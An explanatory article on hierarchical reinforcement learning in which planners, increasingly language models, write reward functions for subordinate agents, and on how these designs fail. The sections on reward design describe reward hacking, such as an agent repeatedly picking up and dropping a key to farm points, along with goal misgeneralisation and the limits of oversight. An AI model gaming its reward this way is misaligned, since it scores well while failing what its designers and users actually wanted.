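# Planners that write reward functions for narrower reinforcement learning agents, and how the arrangement fails

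## What it means for a planner to set rewards for other agents

In some AI systems, a planner splits a task into subtasks and writes a specification of success for each one, which can be a goal state, an instruction or a piece of code. Subordinate agents learn to satisfy these specifications, usually by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1990s, at first for mazes and later for video games and robots. Since about 2023, the planner has often been a language model that writes the reward as a program. Each agent learns from the planner's description of a subtask rather than from the whole task that someone wants done, so if the description is wrong, a well-trained agent will reliably do the wrong thing.

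### Reinforcement learning in five squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, illustrates the basic terms with a world of five squares in a column. The agent starts on one of the three middle squares and moves up or down one square at a time. The episode ends when it reaches the top or bottom square. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the bottom square and 0 for every other move.

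The square the agent occupies is the state, and up and down are the actions. The reward function gives a number to each state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best one here is to move down from every square. The agent learns by trying moves, observing the rewards that follow, and shifting toward moves that led to larger totals. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns while learning than the best policy would have earned. If the agent ends up at the top in 40 episodes before it settles on moving down, its regret is 40 points.

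The total usually counts later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the middle squares are numbered 1 to 3 from the top and γ is 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from square 3, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 1. Moving up from square 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, because the agent then has to come back. With γ at 1, moving up from square 2 is worth the same as moving down, so the values don't favor either direction. With γ at 0, every move from square 2 has a value of 0, because the reward is two steps away. Murphy leaves the choice of both γ and the reward function to the designer.

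The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent acts and rewards still count. The task here can be done in three moves, so a sparse reward (one that is zero almost everywhere) causes little trouble, but it would cause a lot over three hundred moves.

### The loop between planner and subordinate

DoorKey is a small grid puzzle in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, and gets a reward only at the end. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) used it to test a system that goes through most of the loop.

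The planner, a language model, first reads a description of the environment and proposes several ways to divide the task into subtasks, such as "pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal", or the same list with walking to the key and walking to the door added.

To write the specification, the model next drafts several reward functions, each of which depends on the state, the action and the active subtask. The system runs each draft in the environment to check that it works, then uses a second prompt to have the model choose among the drafts that passed.

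Then a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent, while a separate vision-language model identifies the active subtask from the picture of the grid. This design uses one network for all the subtasks, while other systems train a separate agent for each. In both cases, the next subtask has to start in whatever state the previous one ended in, even if that state is unsuitable.

The report that comes back gives only the average total reward an agent reached with each list. Agents reached a higher average reward and learned faster with the three-part list than with the five-part one. The three-part list also beat a fixed instruction to go to the goal.

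The last step, revision, is only a choice among drafts here. The language model does not read an account of what the agent did and then rewrite the reward, as the planner does in Eureka, a reward-writing system from 2024. Some systems skip revision entirely. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) call GPT-4o once to get the list of subtasks, a rule for telling which one is active and a measure of progress. They then train the agent using that output.

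*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the general loop using the example of a robot that has to grasp objects. The specification step identifies grasping as a useful subgoal and defines a reward for holding the object. The learning step trains a policy on that reward and determines where grasping can start and when it is finished. The improvement step then teaches the upper level when grasping is worth choosing. After a report, either the subordinate agent's goal or the planner's decision about when to use that agent can therefore change, though many systems change only the latter.

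### Three versions that are easy to confuse

"The planner sets the subordinate's goal" can describe at least three arrangements, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

In the oldest form of this arrangement, the planner chooses goals at run time for an agent that has already learned to reach goals. Liu's lecture notes, *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as two policies. The upper one picks a goal g from the current observation and the task command, and the lower one picks an action from the observation and g. During training, the lower policy receives a reward of 1 when it comes within a small distance of g, and 0 otherwise. A human wrote that rule in advance, and the planner only supplies g. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the planner can send a worker one of three messages, one for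 each object in a room. The worker's reward always rises as it nears an object, and the message determines which one.

The planner can easily correct a run-time goal by issuing another one. It may run only once every few seconds, while a robot controller may need 50 actions a second. But the planner cannot specify anything outside the goal space, so if goals are positions, it cannot tell the robot to avoid scratching the table. Liu's main worry is mismatch, where the planner issues goals that the lower policy never learned to reach. The agent can also get stuck on a finished subtask if the test for completion misses a success. If the test reports a false success, the planner chooses the next goal as if the agent had reached a state it never reached.

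The arrangement changes when the planner writes the reward function as code and a new policy is trained on it. The language model receives a goal and some information about the environment, typically the variables that a simulator exposes, and returns a program that computes a reward from the state. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the program needs quantities it can read, such as the position of a gripper, which may not be available in real settings with people in them. *Weights or Skills?*, a survey of robot learning by Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), lists seven systems in which a language model writes rewards or training curricula. Four were evaluated in simulation, two on real robots and one in a game. Reward code can express far more than a goal position can, including loopholes, and testing a correction requires another training run.

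The subordinate agent can also be a language model, whose actions are text or computer commands. Its reward often comes from a checker or a suite of tests, and the planner may write the whole training environment, including the checker or tests. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) does this for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Each task consists of an instruction, data, a reference solution, tests and an executable environment. For each existing task, the system decides whether to make it harder, easier or more varied for the current agent, then rewrites all five parts and keeps the result only if it passes static checks and a verification step. The parts have to change together because a new instruction with the old tests can produce a task that nobody can grade, or one whose tests reward something other than what the instruction specifies.

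*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts code-driven environments of this kind by origin. Some wrap existing mathematics and coding problems, some are simplified copies of websites or operating systems, and some are created by a generative model without an existing example to copy. The planner has the most control in the last group, because it writes both the test and the environment in which the agent learns to pass it.

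### Why people build systems this way

A planner sets rewards for other agents mainly because long tasks with sparse rewards are hard to learn. Suppose that an untrained agent in a puzzle like DoorKey completes each of three stages by luck once in 50 attempts. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent receives it about once in 50³, or 125,000, episodes. With a reward for each stage, it receives the first about once in 50 episodes, and once it has learned that stage, the next reward is about another 50 episodes away. Klissarov and colleagues note that planning also gets easier, because hundreds of elementary steps may shrink to a handful of decisions at the upper level, and that it becomes easier to find the decision that caused a failure.

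Somebody still has to write the stage rewards, and doing it by hand takes an expert who knows both the task and how learning algorithms behave. Each new task also needs new rewards. Language models seemed to offer an easier way to write them, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a model does poorly when it only plans or only writes rewards. If it only plans, the agent either gets too little feedback to learn each subtask or depends on a library of ready-made skills. If it only writes rewards, one function has to cover the whole task, and earlier systems of this type needed human feedback or a long search to get that function right. Zhang and colleagues combined planning with reward writing and tested the system on simulated robot arms. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it nearly always succeeded, while the comparison methods succeeded less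 than 15% of the time. The simulators have clean state variables, so the result supports the division of labour more than it supports the rewards' reliability elsewhere.

Elementary actions alone can always express the best policy, so a hierarchy is never necessary in principle, and a badly chosen one can rule the best policy out. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where a more flexible agent might have pushed and jiggled it. They also warn that discovering a good hierarchy from scratch can take more data and computation than solving the task directly. A language model that has already learned that doors need keys removes much of the work of discovering a hierarchy, but the way it splits the task may still be wrong for a particular door.

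### From feudal managers to written rewards

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) described a hierarchy of managers, each with full power to set tasks for the level below and to reward or punish it, under rules about which rewards and information each level sees. On a 32-by-32 maze, the system learned more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning at first and much faster later, though neither method had been tuned much. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the formalism that most later work uses. It defines an "option" as a policy together with the states where it may start and a rule for when it stops. For example, an option for opening a door covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, starts only where there is a door, and stops once the door is open. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets,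 Osindero and colleagues, 2017) applied the feudal idea to deep learning. Its manager network sets directions of travel, and its worker network earns rewards for following them in addition to the game's own reward. In all this work, the form of the reward was determined by people or by fixed formulas that people had written. Language models later wrote the reward functions themselves in Language-to-Rewards (2023), Text2Reward (2024) and Eureka (2024).

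### When the reward and the wish come apart

Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward while failing to do what its author wanted. Murphy gives the example of a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The same can happen with a subtask. Suppose a planner gives 1 point each time the agent picks up the key, in a grid where the agent can also put it down. Over 100 steps, an agent that alternates between the two collects 50 points, while one that picks the key up once and heads for the door collects 1. Deducting a point for each drop would close this loophole. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues build their reward from changes in a progress measure, so that losing progress subtracts as many points as gaining it added.

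Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. People now usually say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Let V be the true value of a policy to the reward's author, and let the written score be U = V + E, where E is error. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy with score u then has a true value of u/2 on average. The best scorer out of 10 random policies has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search finds a better policy on average, but the score overstates its value by 2.3 instead of 1.1.

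Sometimes the problem is worse, because a few policies have enormous scores for reasons unrelated to the task, like the one that juggles the key. Reinforcement learning is a strong enough search to find those policies, and the winner may then be no better at the task than a policy picked at random. In a two-level system, error can enter in two places, because the reward stands in for the subtask and the subtask stands in for a share of the whole task. For example, an agent can perfectly satisfy the subtask "hold the key", but this doesn't help it open a door that has no lock.

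An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. Suppose the reward is for reaching the goal square, but in every training grid that square is in the bottom right corner. The agent may learn to go to the corner instead, which earns the same reward until someone moves the square. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's score under the written reward helps distinguish it from reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a wrong specification and keeps a high score while it misbehaves. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores lower once conditions change, so a test under changed conditions will expose the problem. Fixing reward hacking requires rewriting the specification, while the corner-seeking agent needs more varied training grids.

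Both failures are easiest to catch when a person can watch the agent, but often nobody can. Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that is too long or too hard for a person to judge directly, for instance with the help of other AI systems. A person can read twenty lines of reward code in a few minutes, but it is much harder to predict what policy the agent will learn from that code over millions of training steps. A planner that reads reports and rewrites rewards already does some of this supervision, and it can mistake a high score for success just as a human reader can.

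## Dividing the task and deciding what each level sees

Before a planner can write any reward, someone has to decide where one subtask ends and the next begins, what each agent can observe, and which rewards it receives. Training can't undo a bad choice, and the problem won't show up in a subordinate agent's own score.

### What a cut consists of

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; first published in 2000) describes a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and a learning algorithm learns how to do each one. In the main example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to drive to a passenger on one of four marked squares, pick the passenger up, drive to the destination and put the passenger down. The taxi loses 1 point for each action and 10 for an illegal pickup or putdown, and it gains 20 for a delivery. The programmer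 divides the task into "get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger", both of which use a smaller subtask, "navigate to square t".

For each subtask, the programmer supplies a test for when it ends, a list of the actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward, a number for each state in which it can end. The agent receives the pseudo-reward only during training, on top of the ordinary rewards. For example, navigation may use the four moves but not the pickup action, so the agent never tries illegal pickups while it is learning to drive. These restrictions also rule out some policies. Every policy the system can learn has to pass through states where some subtask ends, so a badly placed ending forces a detour on all of them.

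The upper level compares subtasks by adding the reward it expects during each subtask to the reward it expects afterwards. Suppose a taxi is one move from its passenger, the destination is seven moves beyond, and each action has a reward of −1. Getting the passenger takes one move and a pickup, for a reward of −2. Delivery takes seven moves and a drop-off but earns 20, for a reward of 12, so the total is 10. Designs differ mainly in which of the two rewards, −2 or 12, the lower-level agent sees.

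### Options and feudal designs

Leaving out discounting, a subordinate's total reward for one subtask is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + z(s_T)

where the r terms are the rewards it collects on the way, s_T is its exit state and z is a final reward for ending there. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to bring two families of design under one definition. For an option, z can be the planner's own estimate of how much reward remains to be earned from the exit state. For an agent that pursues a goal, z can be zero.

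If z is the planner's estimate and the subordinate also receives the task's rewards along the way, both levels work to maximize the task reward. The subordinate takes account of what happens after it stops, so it gains nothing by hurrying to a bad exit. The options framework doesn't require this arrangement, and Klissarov and colleagues describe many systems that give each option its own reward. But the arrangement is usual when both levels train together on a single reward, as in Option-Critic (2017). Nothing then keeps the two levels' roles distinct. According to Vezhnevets and colleagues, options trained this way tend to collapse, so that either one option learns the whole task or the planner switches options at every step. Designers usually add a penalty or constraint to keep several options in use, each running for many steps.

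In a feudal design, the planner rewards the subordinate only for meeting the goal the planner sets. The subordinate never receives the task reward, so it can't take over the whole task, and each goal keeps a fixed meaning. But the planner alone has to choose goals that together complete the task.

### Reward hiding

Under a rule that Dayan and Hinton call reward hiding, the planner rewards a subordinate for reaching its assigned goal, even if the goal turns out to be useless. It withholds the reward if the subordinate misses the goal, even if the subordinate solves the larger problem by accident. For example, if the planner sends an agent to the north-east quarter of a maze and the target is in the south-west, the agent still earns full reward for arriving in the north-east.

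The benefit is that low-level agents can become competent before anyone has solved the task. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, each level splits its region into four and orders the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search the current region. Agents learn to cross regions whether or not the target is there, and the skill remains useful after the target moves. The slow start that Dayan and Hinton reported came from the same rule. A planner learned only from moves on which every level below had obeyed, and early in training many moves followed no level's order. On more complex mazes, the advantage in exploration outweighed this waste after fewer iterations.

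Under reward hiding, a subordinate's score measures only how reliably it reaches the goals its planner sets. An agent that is told to reach the north-east quarter and always does so gets a perfect score whether or not going there helps with the overall task. The design can also waste a lot of training, because each subordinate has to learn every goal its planner might set, including the pointless ones.

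### Information hiding

Dayan and Hinton's companion rule, information hiding, restricts what the levels know about each other. A subordinate doesn't know what larger task its planner is working on. The planner knows whether its subordinate met a goal and at what cost, but not how.

In Dietterich's taxi problem, hiding irrelevant facts from parts of the hierarchy cuts the number of values it has to store from 14,000 to 632. An ordinary learner, with 500 states and six actions, stores 3,000. Navigation doesn't depend on who is in the taxi or where they want to go, so dropping those facts cuts its share from 8,000 values to 400, and similar cuts elsewhere account for the rest. In a separate navigation task, the hierarchical learner was much slower than the ordinary one when nothing was hidden, but about three times as fast when irrelevant facts were. A hierarchy can also speed up learning when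 there is little to hide. In a large maze of corridors where almost nothing was irrelevant, Dietterich's hierarchical learner converged about ten times faster than the ordinary one.

Hiding a variable that looks irrelevant to an agent's task can make the agent's rewards unpredictable. Dietterich gives the taxi a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. A designer would naturally hide the fuel gauge from the navigation agent, because choosing a route to a square seems to have nothing to do with fuel. The agent then sometimes loses 20 points for a move instead of the usual 1, and it can't predict when from what it observes. To fix this, Dietterich assigns the penalty to the top level, which can see the gauge and decides when to refuel.

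Hiding detail can also hurt the planner. Suppose a wall divides one region of a maze in two, and only the eastern half has an exit to the east. A planner that sees only "the agent is in this region" cannot learn why an order to go east sometimes works and sometimes fails. Dayan and Hinton warn that losing such detail can make a problem insoluble. In their design, each level also chooses using only the values learned at that level. Dietterich's method adds the values learned at the levels below, and he reports that it did better on Dayan and Hinton's task for that reason.

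### FeUdal Networks: letting some of the task reward through

Vezhnevets and colleagues kept the feudal structure but relaxed reward hiding. Their lower level, the worker, maximises

R + αR_I

where R is the total reward from the game, R_I is the total reward for following the planner's goals, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A goal is a direction in a space of features that the planner learns. The worker's goal reward measures how closely the recent change in those features points in the requested directions, with 1 for a perfect match. The planner learns from the game reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues also blocked the worker's training signal from adjusting the planner's goals, because the goals would otherwise have become internal variables with no meaning of their own.

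The weight α determines how much the worker gains from following the planner's goal relative to scoring in the game. With α at 0.5, one point in the game is worth as much as two steps of perfect goal-following, so the worker will leave the requested direction to collect a point if it loses less than two steps' worth of goal reward by doing so. This is useful when the planner has overlooked something valuable. It also means that a high total reward no longer shows that the worker followed the requested direction, unless someone records the two rewards separately.

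On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, the full system solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while a non-hierarchical network took more than 300 million. That comparison tests the whole architecture. The evidence about reward hiding comes from a version whose worker received only the goal reward. This version did better than the other altered versions it was compared with but worse than the full system, so some task reward helped. The best amount seems to depend on the game. Scores rose with α on Gravitar and Amidar, while other games did best with a lower α.

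### Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies: messages as rewards

In some tasks, each agent's role already determines what it can see. One of the tests in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* has a speaker that can see which landmark is the target but can't move, and a listener that can move but doesn't know the target. The natural division makes the speaker the planner. Its message picks the landmark that the listener is rewarded for approaching, whether or not that landmark is the target. Only the speaker's reward, which is the negative of the listener's distance from the target, depends on which landmark is correct.

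The comparison methods gave both agents the same task reward. One of these methods, MADDPG, also gave each agent its own evaluator during training, which received every agent's observations and actions.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | Walking to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.6 | −6.6 | −17.3 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.8 | −16.0 | −19.6 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.2 | −18.5 | −19.0 |
| 10 | 6 | −9.0 | −19.8 | −19.0 |

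The figures are average rewards per episode, so values closer to zero are better. The feudal division of the task made no difference on the smallest problem but a large difference when there were more landmarks or listeners. With ten listeners, MADDPG did slightly worse than an agent that ignored all messages and walked to the middle of the landmarks.

These results relied on training the listeners for 10,000 episodes before the speaker began to learn, and on making the speaker repeat each message for 8 of an episode's 25 steps. Without the repeats, performance fell to about MADDPG's level, because a listener can't learn to reach a goal that changes at every step. People also chose the landmarks as the possible goals, so the speaker never had to invent a subtask.

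Reward hiding was incomplete here too. In a harder version with three moving agents, the collision penalty applied to the agents but not to the speaker. These agents rarely collided, while agents under the shared-reward methods collided more than four times as often. The fuel penalty in the taxi task went to the planner rather than the subordinates, but both tasks follow the principle that a penalty should go to the level that can foresee and avoid it.

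### Two doors

Rewarding each agent only for its own part can fail even when every agent does its part perfectly. Suppose a robot must leave a room and reach a target outside, losing 1 point for each step. One subordinate agent learns to leave the room, and another learns to reach the target from wherever the first one stops. The room has two doors, and leaving through either one satisfies the first agent's specification equally well.

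| Door | Steps to leave | Steps left to the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The first agent compares −3 with −5 and takes the near door. The second then walks the shortest route from there, 12 steps. The robot needs 15 steps in total instead of 9, although both agents have the best possible score on their own subtasks and neither has exploited a loophole. More training won't help. The whole system gets worse as the first agent improves at its subtask, since a half-trained agent that still picked a door at random would average 12 steps in total.

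Dietterich calls the 15-step solution recursively optimal, meaning each part is the best possible given the parts below it. A hierarchically optimal solution has the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. Here that is the 9-step route, because the hierarchy allows the robot to use the far door. A better route might exist outside the hierarchy, such as through a window that the "leave the room" subtask doesn't let the robot use. Dietterich proved that the MAXQ learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, so in this room it would reliably learn the 15-step route. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had missed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one end state.

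An agent that minimises its own steps picks the nearer door, which is the wrong choice whenever that door adds more steps to the rest of the route than it saves on the way there. In this room, the nearer door is 3 steps away instead of 5 but leaves 12 steps instead of 4, so choosing it saves 2 steps, adds 8, and makes the whole route 6 steps longer.

A designer might accept this risk because the agent can then be reused. If the target moves to a square just outside the near door, the same agent's choice becomes the right one without retraining. An agent that always picks the better door has to know where the target is, and with 20 possible targets it may face 20 times as many distinct situations. Dietterich prefers simple, reusable subtasks and would depart from them only where the loss in performance matters. That preference is based on small grid worlds in which the learner stores a separate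 value for every situation. A neural network can share what it learns across similar situations, so simple subtasks may save less training in current systems.

### Losses along the way

A subtask can also do damage before the agent reaches its exit. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes a world of two rooms joined by a single doorway, which rules out the two-door problem. Between the start and the doorway is a field of squares where the agent loses 1 point per step. An agent rewarded only for reaching the doorway quickly walks through the field, because the subtask's reward leaves out the penalty. An agent that keeps the task's own rewards during the subtask goes around. When a planner could use the first agent's behaviour as a ready-made step, it took longer to find the best route than with single moves alone,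 but with the second agent's behaviour it was much faster.

Committing to a subtask until it ends has a price as well. Liu and Jing measured it in a small grid world with random moves, where each step costs 1 point:

| Planner trained to | Runs each subtask to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Run each subtask to its end | −12 | −11 |
| Choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

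Letting the first planner revise its choices saves 1 point, and training it to expect that freedom saves 3 more. The −14 shows that changing only the training makes the result worse than the original, because a planner that expects to reconsider makes riskier choices and then has to see them through. Committing is still useful for exploration. In Liu and Jing's experiments on a four-room grid, agents that reconsidered at every step from the start of training learned poorly. Agents did better when they committed while collecting experience and reconsidered once deployed.

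### Checking for a bad cut

A designer can check for the two-door problem without any training by listing the states in which each subtask can end and estimating how much work remains from each. If there is only one such state, or about the same amount of work remains from all of them, the choice of exit can't matter much. Otherwise, the designer can add a bonus for the better exit, if somebody knows how large to make it. The planner can also have separate subtasks for the near door and the far door and choose between them, but this means training two policies instead of one, and four in a room with four doors. Or the agent can learn where the target is, which makes it less reusable. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a MAXQ designer can add such facts to selected subtasks and leave the others simple.

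When nobody can estimate the remaining work in advance, designers can use the trained planner's values to find where the agents see too little. Dietterich suggests measuring how much those values vary across states that an agent can't tell apart. If "outside the room" covers one state with a value of −12 and another with a value of −4, the label omits an important distinction. Splitting the label fixes this, but the agent then needs experience of both cases.

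Another test is to let a trained planner choose again after every action and see whether the total improves. An improvement means the subtasks were running too long, but a lack of improvement proves little. In the two-door room, for example, the planner has only one subtask for leaving, so it would choose that one at every step and still take 15. Using this as a permanent fix also requires the planner to have value estimates for states in the middle of subtasks and to act at every step, which takes a lot of computation if the planner is a large language model.

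Some faults show up in the log as a loop. Dietterich describes a version of the two-room maze in which the second room's subtask ends when the robot reaches the target or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the target, so the robot walks back into the first room, whose subtask sends it out again. The task never finishes, even though each subtask keeps ending successfully. The fix is to still end the subtask when the robot leaves the room, but with a penalty of, say, 100 points. Every subtask then needs one test for whether it has ended and another for whether it has succeeded, and Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes in both.

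The planner may also set a subgoal that its subordinate can't reach. In *SCOPE* (2025), a system for text-based environments, the planner practises in a simulation that first tests whether the trained subordinate can reach a proposed subgoal within a fixed number of steps. This can catch impossible subgoals before deployment, but it requires building a model of the environment. Where that model is wrong, the test will pass some impossible subgoals and reject some achievable ones.

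If the task is small enough, the most direct way to check for a loss from dividing it is to train a single agent on the whole task and compare totals. In the two-door room, that agent would find the 9-step route, and the comparison would show the loss. Tasks that need a hierarchy are too long for this, so the comparison has to use a shortened copy, which may leave out the choice that produces the loss, such as the choice between two doors.

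## Choosing the form of the specification

After dividing a task, the planner has to describe success on each part in a form that a person, a program or another model can check. The form limits which rules the planner can state. For example, the owner of a robot that carries apples and eggs from a table to a sink may want it to alternate between the two, and to keep away from a stool whenever it is handling eggs. A goal position can specify where the food should end up, but it can't express either rule. An English sentence can express both, but then something has to judge from camera images whether the robot obeyed.

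| Form | What it can express | Who can read it | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state or direction | Where to end up, or which way to go | Anyone, if goals are positions; often nobody, if the planner learned its own goal space | The agent gets there in an unwanted way, or matches the wrong features of the goal |
| Natural-language instruction | Almost anything, including order and manner | Anyone | The judge loses track of what has already happened |
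| Reward code | Anything computable from the variables it receives | Programmers | The code relies on a poor stand-in for a missing variable |
| Reward machine | Order, repetition and conditions on earlier events, but not open-ended counting | Most people, if the events have clear names | A detector misses an event or reports one that never happened |
| Rubric or generated test | Any quality that a grader or program can check in the finished work | Anyone for a rubric, programmers for a test | The grader accepts partial answers, or the list leaves out important faults |

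### Goals and instructions

A goal is easy to check because the agent succeeds when it gets close enough, but someone has to choose how to measure the distance. *LIMT* (2024), a system that trains a robot agent on several tasks, multiplies the gap between the robot's current and target joint readings by a list of weights, so some readings count more than others. Suppose a gripper is 0.1 metres from its target position and 0.5 radians from its target angle. With equal weights, the angle makes up five-sixths of the error, so the agent gains most by turning its wrist, even if only the position matters for the task.

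An instruction avoids this problem, but reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward. One way to get one is to show a vision-language model the instruction and pictures of the agent, and ask whether the agent has succeeded. This works for "open the drawer", because the last picture shows whether the drawer is open. It is harder for "visit the red triangle, then the green one", because the last picture may look the same whether or not the agent went to the red triangle first.

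### Rewards that take the subtask as an input

Reward code can be very precise, but only about the variables it receives. Usually these are the state and the action, so the reward has the form r(s, a). Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, call this a flat reward and propose a separate reward for each level instead:

- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s while carrying out subtask o.
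- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) gives a number for starting subtask o in state s when the previous subtask was o⁻.

The low-level reward covers how to carry out a subtask, and the high-level reward covers which subtask should follow which. The apples and eggs come from one of their experiments, in which the language model GPT-4o wrote both rewards. Its r_L deducts 2 points for being within 1.5 metres of the stool when o is picking up or putting down an egg. Its r_H adds 8 points when the robot goes for a different kind of food from the one it has just delivered, and deducts 2 if it repeats a kind while the other is still available. These points are added to the subordinate agent's usual reward for completing its subtask and to the planner's usual task reward.

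Qian and colleagues prove that this pair can express rules that no flat reward can. For the rule about manner, suppose the robot is near the stool, empty-handed and about to step forward. The step should carry a 2-point penalty if the robot is on its way to an egg and no penalty if it is on its way to an apple. The state and action are the same in both cases, so r(s, a) has to give both the same number, but the low-level reward can give different numbers because o differs.

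The argument about order is similar. Suppose two subtasks, o₁ and o₁′, both end in the same state s\*, and the designer wants o₂ to follow o₁ and o₂′ to follow o₁′. For example, the sink may hold one apple and one egg, and the right next step depends on which arrived last. The high-level reward can satisfy both conditions:

r_H(o₁, s\*, o₂) > r_H(o₁, s\*, o₂′)

r_H(o₁′, s\*, o₂′) > r_H(o₁′, s\*, o₂)

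A flat reward gives the same values from s\* onward whatever came before, so it can't reward different next steps for different histories. The two-level form can, and it can also reproduce any flat reward by leaving the extra inputs unused, so it is strictly more expressive.

The proof depends on what the state leaves out. Suppose a rescue robot should avoid danger zones only while delivering an object. If the state contains only the robot's position, a flat reward has to penalise the zones on every trip or on none. But in Rescue World, another of Qian and colleagues' test environments, the state also includes what the robot is holding. The robot holds something only while delivering it, so a flat reward can apply the penalty only when the robot's hands are full, as GPT-4o's flat code did. The stool rule is a better example of the limit, because a robot on its way to fetch an egg has empty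 hands.

A designer can often get the same benefit by adding the missing fact to the state. The two-level form adds only the current subtask and the one before it, which isn't enough for some rules. Suppose the rule is "no more than two of a kind in a row", and the sink holds two apples and an egg, with an apple delivered last. The order may have been apple, egg, apple, which allows another apple, or egg, apple, apple, which doesn't. The high-level reward has the same inputs in both cases, so it can't give them different values.

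### How well a language model writes them

Qian and colleagues' method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), gives GPT-4o a description of the task, parts of the environment's code, a list of subtasks and actions, and the desired behaviour described in English. GPT-4o writes eight drafts of the low-level reward. L2HR discards drafts that don't compile or that use unavailable variables, trains a subordinate agent on each remaining draft, and keeps the agents that still complete their subtasks. It then does the same for the high-level reward, using the agents it kept. Unlike Eureka, it doesn't revise rewards after training.

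The comparison method had GPT-4o write a single flat reward. Each method ran three times, for 24 drafts in each of three simulated environments. In Rescue World, the robot should deliver all supplies of one type before switching to the other and avoid danger zones while carrying them. iTHOR is the household simulator with the apples, eggs and stool. In Kitchen, the agent makes a salad and should chop the ingredients in a set order. Its movements are pre-programmed, so there is no rule about manner. The table gives the share of task-completing policies that followed each rule as well as possible.

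| Environment | Reward | Order | Manner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Flat | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Rescue World | Two-level | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | Flat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| iTHOR | Two-level | 87.5% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Flat | 10% | – | 10% |
| Kitchen | Two-level | 92.9% | – | 92.9% |

Qian and colleagues also trained agents on rewards written by experts, which helps show whether a failure comes from the form of the reward or from the writer's mistakes. In iTHOR, the experts' flat reward never produced the right order. The agent got a perfect score for avoiding the stool, but only because it avoided the stool on every trip, including trips for apples. In Kitchen, the experts' flat reward worked every time, while GPT-4o's worked in one policy out of ten. A flat reward can express the chopping order there, but the code has to work out from grid coordinates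 which ingredient the agent is chopping. The two-level version only has to check whether the subtask is "chop onion".

The percentages are higher than the method's overall success rate because they leave out drafts that failed earlier. With 24 drafts, 69.2% can only be 9 out of 13, so 11 of the two-level drafts in Rescue World had already failed. The two-level method also had some help from its prompts, which gave the rule about order and the rule about manner separately, while the flat prompt combined them. In practice, a person or the planner would first have to work out which level each rule belongs to.

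Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people online and kept the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Each person watched videos only of agents that had completed the task, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how well each agent followed the rules on a scale from 1 to 5. In Rescue World, two-level agents averaged 4.76 for delivering one type at a time, against 2.42 for flat agents. Overall, two-level agents averaged 4.64 and flat agents 3.46, with similar ratings for safety. In Kitchen, two-level agents averaged 4.47 for chopping order, against 1.70 for flat agents. But only 54% of the two-level policies in Rescue World got a perfect rating from every viewer.

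### Where the generated rewards failed

Many of the flat rewards failed because GPT-4o wrote code that depended on a fact it could not look up. One draft for Rescue World needed the type of the last delivered object, but it set that variable to −1, with a comment that the value would come from context. No object has the type −1, so the agent could never receive the bonus for repeating a type. The code runs without an error, and a reader who looks only at the variable names would think it enforced the rule.

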